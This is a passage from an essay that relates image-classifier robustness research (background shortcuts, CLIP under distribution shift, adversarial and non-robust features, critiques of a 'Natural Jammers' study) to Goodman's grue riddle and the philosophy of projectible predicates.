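| AlexNet | 56.2% | 14.2% | 10.1% | 21.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.5% | 27.6% | 19.4% | 32.1% |
| VGG-16 | 71.4% | 28.3% | 16.8% | 27.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% | 35.4% |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.8% | 30.9% | 26.8% | 41.3% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.0% | 66.3% | 58.2% | 87.7% |

ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 have the same accuracy on ImageNet, but ResNet-50 is about five points better on ObjectNet and about six points worse on renditions. Which network is more robust therefore depends on where the new images come from.

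Networks with similar accuracy can be right about different images. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) combined a ResNet-50 that scored 76.5% on ImageNet with a model trained very differently that scored 75.5%. Together they scored 83.4%, so each must have used information that the other did not use or gave too little weight.

Still, in the first five rows of the table, networks that do better on ImageNet mostly do better elsewhere, although all of them lose a great deal of accuracy. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022) cites several large studies in which ImageNet classifiers lost accuracy on new sources in a consistent pattern. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line" because networks fall close to a line on a plot of their accuracy on a new source against their accuracy on the original one.

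The slope of the line depends on the shift, so the line is not a general law. In the cow example, a rule that switches from shape to background gains five points in training conditions and loses 85 when the match is reversed. If networks differed mainly in how much they relied on the background, those that were more accurate in training conditions would be less accurate after the reversal. A rising line suggests that most useful cues still predicted the correct label after the shift, so it is weak evidence about a source where one of them has reversed.

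### Models trained on captions

CLIP departs from the trend in the table. With the same ImageNet accuracy as ResNet-50, it scores 30 points higher on ObjectNet and 52 points higher on renditions. It learned from about 400 million images paired with text from the internet, while the other networks learned from ImageNet's labeled photographs. Taesiri and colleagues suggest that this exposed it to many more poses and styles. If so, drawings and odd viewpoints were less of a shift for CLIP than for the others, and its scores don't show how it would do on kinds of images that were new to it. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* reports that even a mild shift, if it is rare in CLIP's training data, can hurt CLIP models disproportionately compared with models trained from scratch.

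CLIP still uses backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that on Waterbirds, CLIP recognized 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% on water. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) compares CLIP with other ImageNet models on ten kinds of variation in pictures. CLIP models were more robust to six of them, including texture, color and shape, but about as robust as the others to changes in background.

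*SwordBench* (2026) describes CounterAnimal, a test designed for CLIP models, as a set of photographs of animals on common backgrounds and on uncommon ones, such as a polar bear on grass. CLIP models did significantly worse with the uncommon backgrounds, which seems to show that they relied on the common ones.

Part of this drop has another cause. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that with the backgrounds replaced by gray and the photographs cropped to the animal, the gap between the two sets stayed at around 10% and 6% for two of the larger models. The animals in the uncommon photographs must have been harder to recognize for some reason other than the background, perhaps their pose or size.

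A model can also rely on the background when its answer is correct. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) describes a model that correctly identified a water ouzel, a small river bird, from the water around it. Another model mistook a jaguar for a cheetah while focusing on the animal. If we measured reliance on the background by counting mistakes, we would wrongly include the jaguar and miss the ouzel.

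*From What to How* (2025) searches CLIP models for components that contribute unexpectedly strongly to confident answers. It found more than 220 failures, including some caused by labels with two meanings, such as "crane", and by text in the image. CLIP was more robust to misleading visual cues than simple classifiers trained on labels, but considerably worse at handling ambiguous words and printed text. Training on captions appears to have weakened some shortcuts and introduced others.

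### Looking for features that hold in every environment

A person who doesn't know which cue is the shortcut may still be able to find it by comparing several sources. Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a version of this idea for neural networks in 2019. They divide the training data by source and call each source an environment. They then look for a feature $f$ that has the same relation to the label in any two environments $e$ and $e'$:

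$$P_e(y \mid f(x)) = P_{e'}(y \mid f(x))$$

Suppose the background predicts the animal correctly 95% of the time in one region and 80% in another, while shape predicts it correctly 90% of the time in both. The probability that an animal with a cow's shape is a cow is the same in both regions, but the probability that an animal on grass is a cow changes, so the criterion keeps shape and rejects the background. If shape is equally reliable in a third region, the resulting classifier will score 90% there, whatever the background.

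The criterion can't distinguish the cues if the background matches 95% of the time in both regions. More data from the same two regions would not help, because the useful evidence comes from differences between regions. A relation that has held in every region so far may also change in the next one.

It can also reject a good feature. Suppose cows are only 10% of the animals in the second region. Out of 100 animals there, nine cows and nine camels will have a cow's shape, so the probability that an animal with this shape is a cow falls to 0.50. Shape is still as accurate for each animal, but the probability of the label given the shape has changed because the proportions of cows and camels have changed. The earlier definition of core features avoids this problem by comparing $P(x^c \mid y)$ instead, which stays the same when only those proportions change.

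Even that quantity can vary for the intended feature. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* changed the mix of species within a minority group of Waterbirds, and most of the methods it compared lost accuracy on that group. Herons and ducks are both waterbirds but look different, so what waterbirds look like in a place depends on which species live there.

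Some older methods make the overall distribution of a network's features similar in the training source and the new one, without using labels from the new source. This may strengthen a shortcut, because a feature can be equally common in both sources and still indicate different classes in each. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) explains that these methods often align backgrounds or colors rather than the intended features. In its tests, some of them did worse than ordinary training.

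### Images that only a robust network gets right

The experiments so far concern visible cues, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Natural Jammers* that non-robust features sometimes mislead networks on photographs that nobody has attacked. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Both networks were right on 66.14% of the images and both were wrong on 19.57%. Only the standard network was right on 10.00%, which they call the Spurious Set. Only the adversarially trained network was right on the other 4.28%, or 2,140 images, which they call the Jammed Set. A natural jammer, on their account, is a non-robust signal that points to the wrong label in an image from the Jammed Set.

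However, any two networks disagree about some images. Zhang and colleagues don't report the same comparison for two standard networks, but research on software updates provides the numbers. Engineers who replace a classifier with a better one want to know how many images the new one will get wrong that the old one got right. *ELODI* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) reports this for a standard ResNet-18 and a standard ResNet-50, and *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) reports it for pairs of networks with the same design. Some entries in the next table follow from their error rates by subtraction.

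| Pair of networks | Only the more accurate one right | Only the less accurate one right |
|---|---|---|
| Standard and robust ResNet-50 | 10.00% | 4.28% |
| Standard ResNet-50 and standard ResNet-18 | 9.88% | 4.30% |
| Two standard ResNet-18s | 6.44% | 6.39% |
| Two standard ResNet-152s, equally accurate | about 5.2% | about 5.2% |

The first two rows are almost identical, although no network in the second row had adversarial training. (Another measurement by Zhao and colleagues gives 3.92% instead of 4.30%.) The sizes of the Jammed and Spurious Sets are therefore not evidence that non-robust features are responsible, since a less accurate network of another kind would produce sets of about the same size.

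Many of these images are probably just hard. *Trivial or impossible* (2021) compares 13 variants of ResNet-18 and reports that 48.2% of ImageNet images were classified correctly by all of them and 14.3% by none. Every difference in their accuracy came from the remaining 37.5%. Such disagreement is also expected in theory. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) proves that, on average, two training runs give different labels at a rate equal to their error rate, if the runs taken together are neither overconfident nor underconfident.

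### Filtering, grafting and cropping

Zhang and colleagues also tried to show what misleads the standard network by filtering fine detail out of the images. At one setting, the network's accuracy on the Jammed Set rose from 0% to 31.8%, while its accuracy on the images both networks had classified correctly fell from 100% to 85.1%. At a stronger setting, its accuracy on the Spurious Set fell from 100% to 23.7%. They conclude that fine detail misleads the network in the Jammed Set and supports its correct answers in the Spurious Set.

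The way the images were selected explains the direction of these changes. The standard network is wrong about every image in the Jammed Set by definition, so changing the images can't lower its accuracy. In the Spurious Set, accuracy can only fall or stay the same. Selection doesn't explain the size of the changes. A useful control would apply the same filter to images that a standard ResNet-18 gets right and a standard ResNet-50 gets wrong. If filtering corrected far fewer than 31.8% of those errors, fine detail would have a special role in the Jammed Set. The filter corrected about 680 jammed images and caused errors on about 4,900 images that both networks had got right, so fine detail helps much more often than it misleads.

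Zhang and colleagues next added the fine detail from a jammed image to the coarse structure of an image that both networks had labeled correctly. The standard network gave the combined image the jammed image's wrong label only 0.17% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a random label among 1,000 classes. When they recombined the two parts of the same jammed image, the network repeated its mistake 99.9% of the time, so the splitting method didn't cause the failure to transfer. They infer that the fine detail misleads the network only when it is precisely aligned with the structure of its own image.

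The result is good evidence that the fine detail in these images isn't a pattern that leads a network to answer, say, "gibbon" wherever it appears. But the host images may have been too easy. Both networks had labeled them correctly, so most probably contained strong evidence for the right label, and the detail might change a network's answer only when the image is doubtful. The standard network's confidence fits this explanation, averaging 0.52 on its wrong answers in the Jammed Set and 0.66 on its correct answers in the Spurious Set. Grafting the detail onto doubtful images would help separate the effect of alignment from that of difficulty.

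Zhang and colleagues find their cropping result the most puzzling. When they cut 2% off the edges and enlarged the rest to the original size, 738 of the 2,140 jammed images stopped being jammed and 873 others became jammed. They call this the Substitution Paradox because individual jammers disappear but the total hardly changes.

Chance would produce the same pattern. Suppose a network is unsure about 10% of images, and a slight crop makes it right or wrong on each of these with equal probability. Before the crop, it will misclassify about 5% of all images. After the crop, it will classify half of those correctly, but it will misclassify about as many of the other doubtful images. The error rate stays at about 5%, although half of the misclassified images are different.

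Image classifiers can change their answers when the same image is cropped differently. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) moved the crop of each image by a single pixel. One version of ResNet-50 changed its answer for 6.1% of randomly chosen images, and another for 14%. Answers should change more often for doubtful images than for random ones. Taesiri and colleagues gave a ResNet-50 36 different crops of each image, and it correctly classified at least 77% of the images it had first misclassified under one or more crops. Having 36 chances inflates that figure, but random guessing would have succeeded on only 3.6% of images. *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation* (2020) reports that averaging a network's answers over crops and other changes corrects some of its ImageNet predictions and makes others wrong.

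Zhang and colleagues' comparison across designs indicates that which images are jammed depends mostly on the networks. They divided the number of images that two Jammed Sets share by the number in at least one of them, so identical sets score 1. Sets from different designs typically scored below 0.15. Sets of this size would score about 0.02 if membership were unrelated across designs, so a score of 0.10 would still mean that some images are jammed more often than chance predicts.

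### Non-robust features on a new source

Apart from a shorter check on six other datasets, *Natural Jammers* uses only ImageNet images and altered copies of them, so it provides little evidence about whether a useful non-robust feature remains useful on other data. Research on adversarially trained networks provides only indirect evidence. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained robust networks on several kinds of images and attacked them on a kind they had not seen. The networks remained robust on the new images, and their degree of robustness was not closely related to how similar those images looked to the training images. In a medical application, training on attacked images greatly improved robustness on new data with little effect on ordinary accuracy.

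Those results show that protection against attacks can carry over to images from a new source. They don't show that the features adversarial training removes would have failed there, or that the remaining features will keep predicting the label. For example, an adversarially trained network can still use grass in the background to identify cows.

A direct test would use networks that have learned only from non-robust features, such as the one Ilyas and colleagues trained on perturbed images with fixed wrong targets. The photographs in CIFAR-10.1, the newer test set, imitate the original collection, so their check on it was close to a held-out test. No one seems to have published a test of such networks on photographs from a clearly different source.

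A simple experiment would be to photograph the same ten classes with different cameras in different places, then compare how much accuracy above the 10% chance level each kind of network keeps. If the fixed-target network fell to 10% while an ordinary one did not, the faint patterns it relies on would probably come from how the original pictures were taken, selected or compressed. If it kept most of its accuracy above chance, the patterns would be more likely to come from the frogs and trucks themselves, although researchers would still have to rule out processing that both sets of cameras share.

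## Which of these features resemble grue

A test with new cameras would show whether the faint patterns in CIFAR-10 keep working elsewhere. It wouldn't settle whether they are like grue, because people can mean at least four things by that comparison:

- The feature agrees with the intended one in every case observed so far and departs from it in later cases.
- Nobody has made predictions with the feature, or with any predicate true of the same things.
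- The feature looks gerrymandered, meaning that people can describe it in their own vocabulary only by stitching unrelated pieces together.
- Predictions that use the feature fail.

Goodman thought people should reject "all emeralds are grue" even before t, when nobody has seen a prediction about grue fail. Scorzato insists on this point. He wants a general rule that describes which hypotheses scientists accept, and he thinks that requiring the rule to show that those hypotheses will probably succeed takes us back to Hume's problem. So failure alone doesn't make a predicate grue-like. For example, "white" is as respectable a predicate as "green", even though Europeans, who had seen only white swans, found out in Australia that "all swans are white" is false.

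### Where the agreement ends

Few shortcuts agree with the intended feature as completely as grue agrees with green. The star-and-moon pictures come closest, because position and shape give the same label in every training picture. In most photograph collections, a few cows stand on sand, and these exceptions are evidence against the background rule. A network may still give the background too much weight, but that is a fault in how it learned from the evidence, unlike the emerald case, where the evidence contains no exceptions.

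People can also look for more exceptions. Nobody can examine, before t, an emerald that someone first examines after t, but anyone can photograph a cow on a beach today. We can compare the two situations by writing how an observation $e$ changes the odds between two hypotheses:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid e)}{P(H_2 \mid e)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(e \mid H_1)}{P(e \mid H_2)}$$

If $H_1$ is "all emeralds are green" and $H_2$ is "all emeralds are grue", the likelihood ratio is 1 for every emerald examined before t, so a million such emeralds leave the odds unchanged. Suppose instead that $H_1$ is that the label "cow" goes with the animal's shape, $H_2$ is that it goes with the ground, and each rule has exceptions 5% of the time. One photograph of a cow on a beach labeled "cow" then multiplies the odds in favor of $H_1$ by 0.95/0.05, or 19.

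In *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, Norton (2004) traces the novelty of Goodman's riddle to the perfect symmetry between the definitions of green and blue and those of grue and bleen. Because of this symmetry, any evidence for projecting green is supposed to favor projecting grue equally. Cow shapes and grass have no such symmetry, so in this respect the engineer's problem is easier than Goodman's.

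Nakkiran's artificial feature $f'$ does have this symmetry with the robust feature $f$ that it imitates. If $N$ is the set of images that the source can produce, we can define either one from the other:

$$f'(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & x \in N \\ -f(x) & x \notin N \end{cases} \qquad f(x) = \begin{cases} f'(x) & x \in N \\ -f'(x) & x \notin N \end{cases}$$

So the definitions don't show which of the two is composite. Researchers prefer $f$ because a tiny change to a photograph can reverse $f'$. But whether a change is tiny depends on how they measure the distance between images, and they chose a measure that suits human eyes. The choice of distance matters for $f$ and $f'$ as the choice of vocabulary matters for green and grue.

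Scorzato's requirement that error bars be unbroken is another way to separate them. He lists grue, measured at the moment t, and deep neural networks among the cases where such error bars are not always available. Someone who knew a photograph's pixel values only approximately might not know whether the image belonged to $N$, and would then have to report that $f'$ was close to 0.9 or close to −0.9, with nothing in between. This is a reason to treat $f'$ as the composite feature, but a limited one, because a computer reads the pixel values in an image file exactly.

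### Does the feature have a name?

"Grass" is an old, short word that people have used in many predictions. "Standing on grass" also easily passes a test proposed by Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who replied to Goodman's first paper on the subject. Carnap tentatively suggested that purely qualitative predicates are projectible and that predicates defined only by a particular time or place are not.

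The pneumonia network is a harder case. Its cue amounted to "taken at this hospital", which refers to a particular place much as "grue" refers to a particular date. The network could detect the metal token, an ordinary visible mark that served as a substitute for the place. The fixed backgrounds of camera traps could work in the same way. Such cues resemble grue more than grass does, because nobody has a reason to trust them beyond a definite boundary.

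Some textures have familiar descriptions, such as "elephant skin" or "striped", but many of the small patterns that a network can use to recognize objects have no name.

Features that people can't see need not be gerrymandered. In the toy problem with 10,000 noisy pixels, the invisible feature is the average brightness, which is simple to describe. Nobody knows whether the faint frog patterns in real photographs also have a short description. A network may represent such a pattern along one direction in a layer while spreading "ear" over many directions. "Ear" would then be the gerrymandered feature when described in terms of those directions.

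A new feature can also acquire a name. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. Its example is "smartphone", which was not a human concept a century ago. By this standard, the differences between men's and women's retinas became human concepts when researchers described them to doctors. Almost no one had used these differences to infer a patient's sex, so their entrenchment was close to zero.

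### Entrenchment without success, and success without entrenchment

The category "grass" has a long record of use, but a classifier that relies on grass makes mistakes on photographs taken at a beach. The faint patterns in the fixed-target experiment had no such record, yet a network that learned from them labeled new photographs correctly more than four times as often as guessing would.

Deng and Varzi (2019), in *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness*, describe another case in which an entrenched predicate projected badly. Two researchers had reported in 2016 that a program could accurately distinguish criminals from other people in portrait photographs. According to a rebuttal, the program mostly detected whether people were frowning. Deng and Varzi introduce the case with Goodman's riddle, which they say learning theory answers by preferring the simplest hypothesis that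 fits the data. But "frowning" is both simple and entrenched, so a preference for simple or entrenched predicates would not have excluded it, and the problem came from how the portraits had been collected.

These cases show that a long record of use doesn't guarantee success and that a feature can succeed without one. They are a weaker objection to Goodman than they seem, because his rule settles only conflicts between predicates of very unequal entrenchment. "Animals on grass are cows" and "animals with a cow's shape are cows" conflict over cows on a beach, but both use entrenched predicates, so the rule doesn't settle which to project. Even when the rule does favor one hypothesis, it doesn't guarantee that the hypothesis is true.

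The rule even gives a sensible answer about the altered photograph of a panda. The visible shape indicates a panda and the faint pattern indicates a gibbon. The rule favors the shape because it has the longer record, and the animal was a panda. On most ordinary photographs, both features indicate the same animal.

In another defense of Goodman, Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, separates saying which inductions are acceptable from explaining why they are, and argues that Goodman was mainly interested in the first. If so, a strange feature that predicts well is no counterexample, because Goodman was describing people's standards and made no claim about which features predict well.

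This defense is harder to maintain now that people accept predictions from image classifiers every day without knowing which features produced them. An accurate description of accepted practice has to include those predictions, but entrenchment doesn't explain why people accept them. They usually do so because the classifier passed a test.

### What the test adds

Goodman's example of the third sons suggests why the test is persuasive. Suppose 30 men are in a room and half of them are third sons. If someone picks ten at random, the chance that all ten are third sons is about one in 10,000. So if all ten do turn out to be third sons, it is very likely that more than half of the men in the room are. The random selection supports this conclusion even though no law of nature connects being in the room with birth order.

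A held-out test works on the same principle. Let $n$ be the number of test images, drawn independently from the source, $\hat a$ the accuracy measured on them, and $a$ the classifier's true accuracy on that source. A theorem by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding implies that

$$P\left(|\hat a - a| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

With 10,000 test images, the chance that the measured accuracy is wrong by two percentage points or more is below 0.0007. The formula holds for any classifier that engineers fixed before the test, whether it uses ears, grass or a pattern that nobody can describe. The feature doesn't have to be simple or entrenched.

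The comparison between backgrounds and third sons is therefore only half right. Within the source, cows on grass are like men picked at random from the room, so earlier cases support predictions about the next. But the sample gives no basis for predictions outside the source, just as a sample of men in the room gives no basis for predictions about a man who could have entered but didn't.

The theorem doesn't help choose between the two hypotheses about emeralds either. A random sample of the emeralds examined before t supports predictions about other emeralds examined before t, and both hypotheses make the same predictions about those. An in-distribution test of a classifier is like examining more emeralds before t.

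### Projectible under which conditions?

One response is to call a feature projectible for a label only within a range of conditions $R$, meaning that observed cases from $R$ support predictions about unobserved cases in $R$. Grass is then projectible for cows within pastures, and the hospital token is projectible for pneumonia within the combined collection of scans.

Scientists already qualify many generalizations in this way. For example, water boils at 100°C at sea level but at about 93°C at an altitude of 2,000 meters, and scientists still treat boiling points as projectible.

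The qualification makes projectibility easy to achieve, though. Grue is projectible within the range "examined before t", and any rule is projectible within the cases where it works. Goodman complained, in a passage Dorst quotes, that existing confirmation theory "works where it works". To avoid this problem, we have to specify the range before looking at the results, in terms that someone can apply to a new image without knowing its label.

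Still, relative projectibility moves Goodman's problem from the feature to the range of conditions without solving it. We could define a strange kind of place that includes pastures photographed before t and beaches photographed later. All the photographs so far come from pastures, and therefore also from places of this kind. If grass has indicated cows in all of them, should we expect it to do so in other pastures, or in other places of the strange kind? We choose pastures, but we can justify that choice only if we have already decided that "pasture" is a better predicate.

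It still makes a practical difference, because people often know more about the conditions than about the feature. Physicists can explain how the boiling point of water depends on air pressure, so they can calculate it for a mountain nobody has climbed. Grass indicates cows because farmers put cows in pastures, so the cue should weaken where they keep cows in barns. Nobody has a comparable explanation of the faint frog patterns, so nobody can say in advance where they will stop working.

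Relying on the prediction can also change the range. Deng and Varzi give the example of police who use arrest records to decide where to patrol. More patrols lead to more arrests in the same neighborhoods, and the new records seem to confirm the prediction. Within that range the rule keeps predicting arrests correctly, but arrests may be a poor guide to crime.

### Buckner's reading of Quine

Buckner thinks a follower of Quine could allow scientists to build on a strange feature that works under known conditions, because Quine's reason for trusting people's sense of similarity was only practical. He asks whether neural networks have revealed a different starting point for science, one that doesn't depend on what human ancestors needed to notice. If starting there let scientists predict and control more, he says, Quine's more pragmatic followers should probably accept it.

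Besides protein folding, he suggests that sensitivity to such features might help explain how networks find strategies that span the whole board in Go. But he cautions that an explanation in terms of features nobody can grasp may never give people a sense of understanding, unless something like an augmented-reality headset lets them see the features.

Buckner's argument places networks at the start of the development Quine describes, from innate groupings to scientific ones, but it is less clear that they have reached the end. A network's groupings come from training that rewarded past success, much as people's innate groupings came from natural selection. They have the same limitation, since training on one source can't favor a feature that holds everywhere over one that holds only in that source. In the passage that Evolving Thoughts reproduces, Quine describes science as moving toward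 "a similarity determined by scientific hypotheses", but a classifier that groups frog photographs well has not yet supplied any hypothesis about frogs.

The retinal study turned a network's success into specific claims about blood vessels and other parts of the eye, which scientists can test without the network. No one has done the same for the patterns that make a CIFAR-10 network classify an image as a frog.

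### Do the features have to be natural kinds?

Other philosophers expect more of a scientific category than useful predictions. Buckner mentions Hilary Putnam, Ruth Millikan and Richard Boyd as influential philosophers who made natural properties central to their accounts of science. Muhammad Ali Khalidi describes how scientists revise their categories until they match real divisions in nature. The members of a good category share properties that are projectible, enter into new generalizations and help explain other things.

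Goodman reversed this order of explanation, holding that entrenchment makes a classification right. On his view, scientists can't check their categories against nature's own divisions, because they can describe those divisions only with the categories they use.

Non-robust features do poorly so far by Khalidi's standard because they support few inferences. Someone who finds the faint frog pattern in a photograph can infer that the label is probably "frog", and perhaps that other networks will agree, whereas knowing that an animal is a frog reveals a great deal about its skin, eggs and diet. The pattern may belong only to photographs of frogs, not to frogs themselves. The retinal differences do better because they concern the eye itself and could support generalizations about hormones or disease, although researchers would have to establish those separately.

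But the standard is too demanding for separating green from grue. John Stuart Mill observed that white things have nothing in common except whiteness and whatever is connected with it, while people keep discovering new properties that all samples of sulphur share. Likewise, a leaf, a traffic light and an emerald have little in common besides being green, yet "green" is the standard example of a projectible predicate. Quine used "kind" loosely enough to include green things. If we do the same, we can't exclude non-robust features merely because they support few other inferences, and a stricter use of "kind" would exclude green as well.

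Khalidi's account is more useful as a guide to what scientists should look for next. A pattern that predicts only one label deserves less confidence outside its original conditions than one that helps explain many things, because there are fewer independent ways to discover that it is wrong.

### When separate networks agree

People have not used non-robust features to make predictions, but many networks may have. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) proposes that if networks discover real patterns, networks with different designs should converge on them. Could this convergence replace entrenchment?

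According to the proposal, classifiers agree on a feature if it is real, but people want to infer that a feature is real because classifiers agree on it. Classifiers can also agree because they share photographs, labels and training methods, which is the weakness of Buckner's triangulation. Agreement would be stronger evidence between classifiers trained in different ways, but Li and colleagues found much less of it there for non-robust features.

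Human entrenchment has a similar weakness. People who have used "green" for thousands of years all had much the same eyes, so their agreement isn't independent evidence either. But they used the word in varied conditions, including forests, deserts and markets, and could drop or refine words that misled them. Ten networks trained on CIFAR-10 have all learned from the same small set of conditions. A closer counterpart to entrenchment would be a feature that classifiers still relied on after years of use in many places, during which engineers replaced the classifiers that failed.

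Even a long record would not show which feature it belonged to. Dorst connects Goodman's rule with a puzzle that Saul Kripke drew from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose that someone has never added numbers as large as 57. "Quus" is an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57, and otherwise gives 5. Every calculation the person has done fits both "plus" and "quus", so those calculations can't settle which one the person meant. Dorst concludes that finding out which predicates are entrenched is no easier than finding out which groupings matter in nature.

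The same difficulty arises for a network that has correctly labeled a million cows in pastures. Its labels are consistent with both "cow" and "large animal on grass". Engineers can at least test it on a cow on a beach. If it answers "camel", they learn that its answers depend on the ground. But they could count that answer as a mistake about cows or as a correct use of a different predicate, depending on what they take the network to be doing.

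*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* suggests that if networks develop the same concepts as people, then people may also acquire concepts by solving hard prediction tasks, without the innate ability to find natural kinds that Quine proposed. This inference is weak for classifiers that learn from labels, because people chose the labels. A network that groups dogs together after training on thousands of pictures labeled "dog" was given that grouping. Agreement between networks and people would be stronger evidence if the networks had learned without labels or captions.

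### The cases compared

The table applies the four claims separately. It splits the fourth into predictions about new cases from the same source and predictions about a different source, because many features succeed at one and fail at the other. "Untested" means that no published experiment seems to have isolated the feature and tested it in that setting. There is little reason to run that test for an adversarial bug, because networks trained on such examples did no better than chance, or barely better, even on images from the original source.

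| Case | Agrees so far, then departs | Record of past use | Gerrymandered in our vocabulary | New cases, same source | Different source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No, it is the intended feature | Long | No | Predicts | Predicts |
| Grue | Yes, exactly | None | Yes | Predicts before t | Untestable before t |
| Background | Mostly, with exceptions | Long | No | Predicts | Often misleads |
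| Texture | Mostly, with exceptions | Long for named textures | Not for named textures | Predicts | Misleads on repainted images |
| Non-robust feature | Departs under attack | None | Unknown for most | Predicts | Untested |
| Adversarial bug | Only the network's overall rule does | None | Unknown | About chance | Untested |
| Retinal cue | No departure found | Very short | No | Predicts | Five of 14 proposed differences held up in two further sets |
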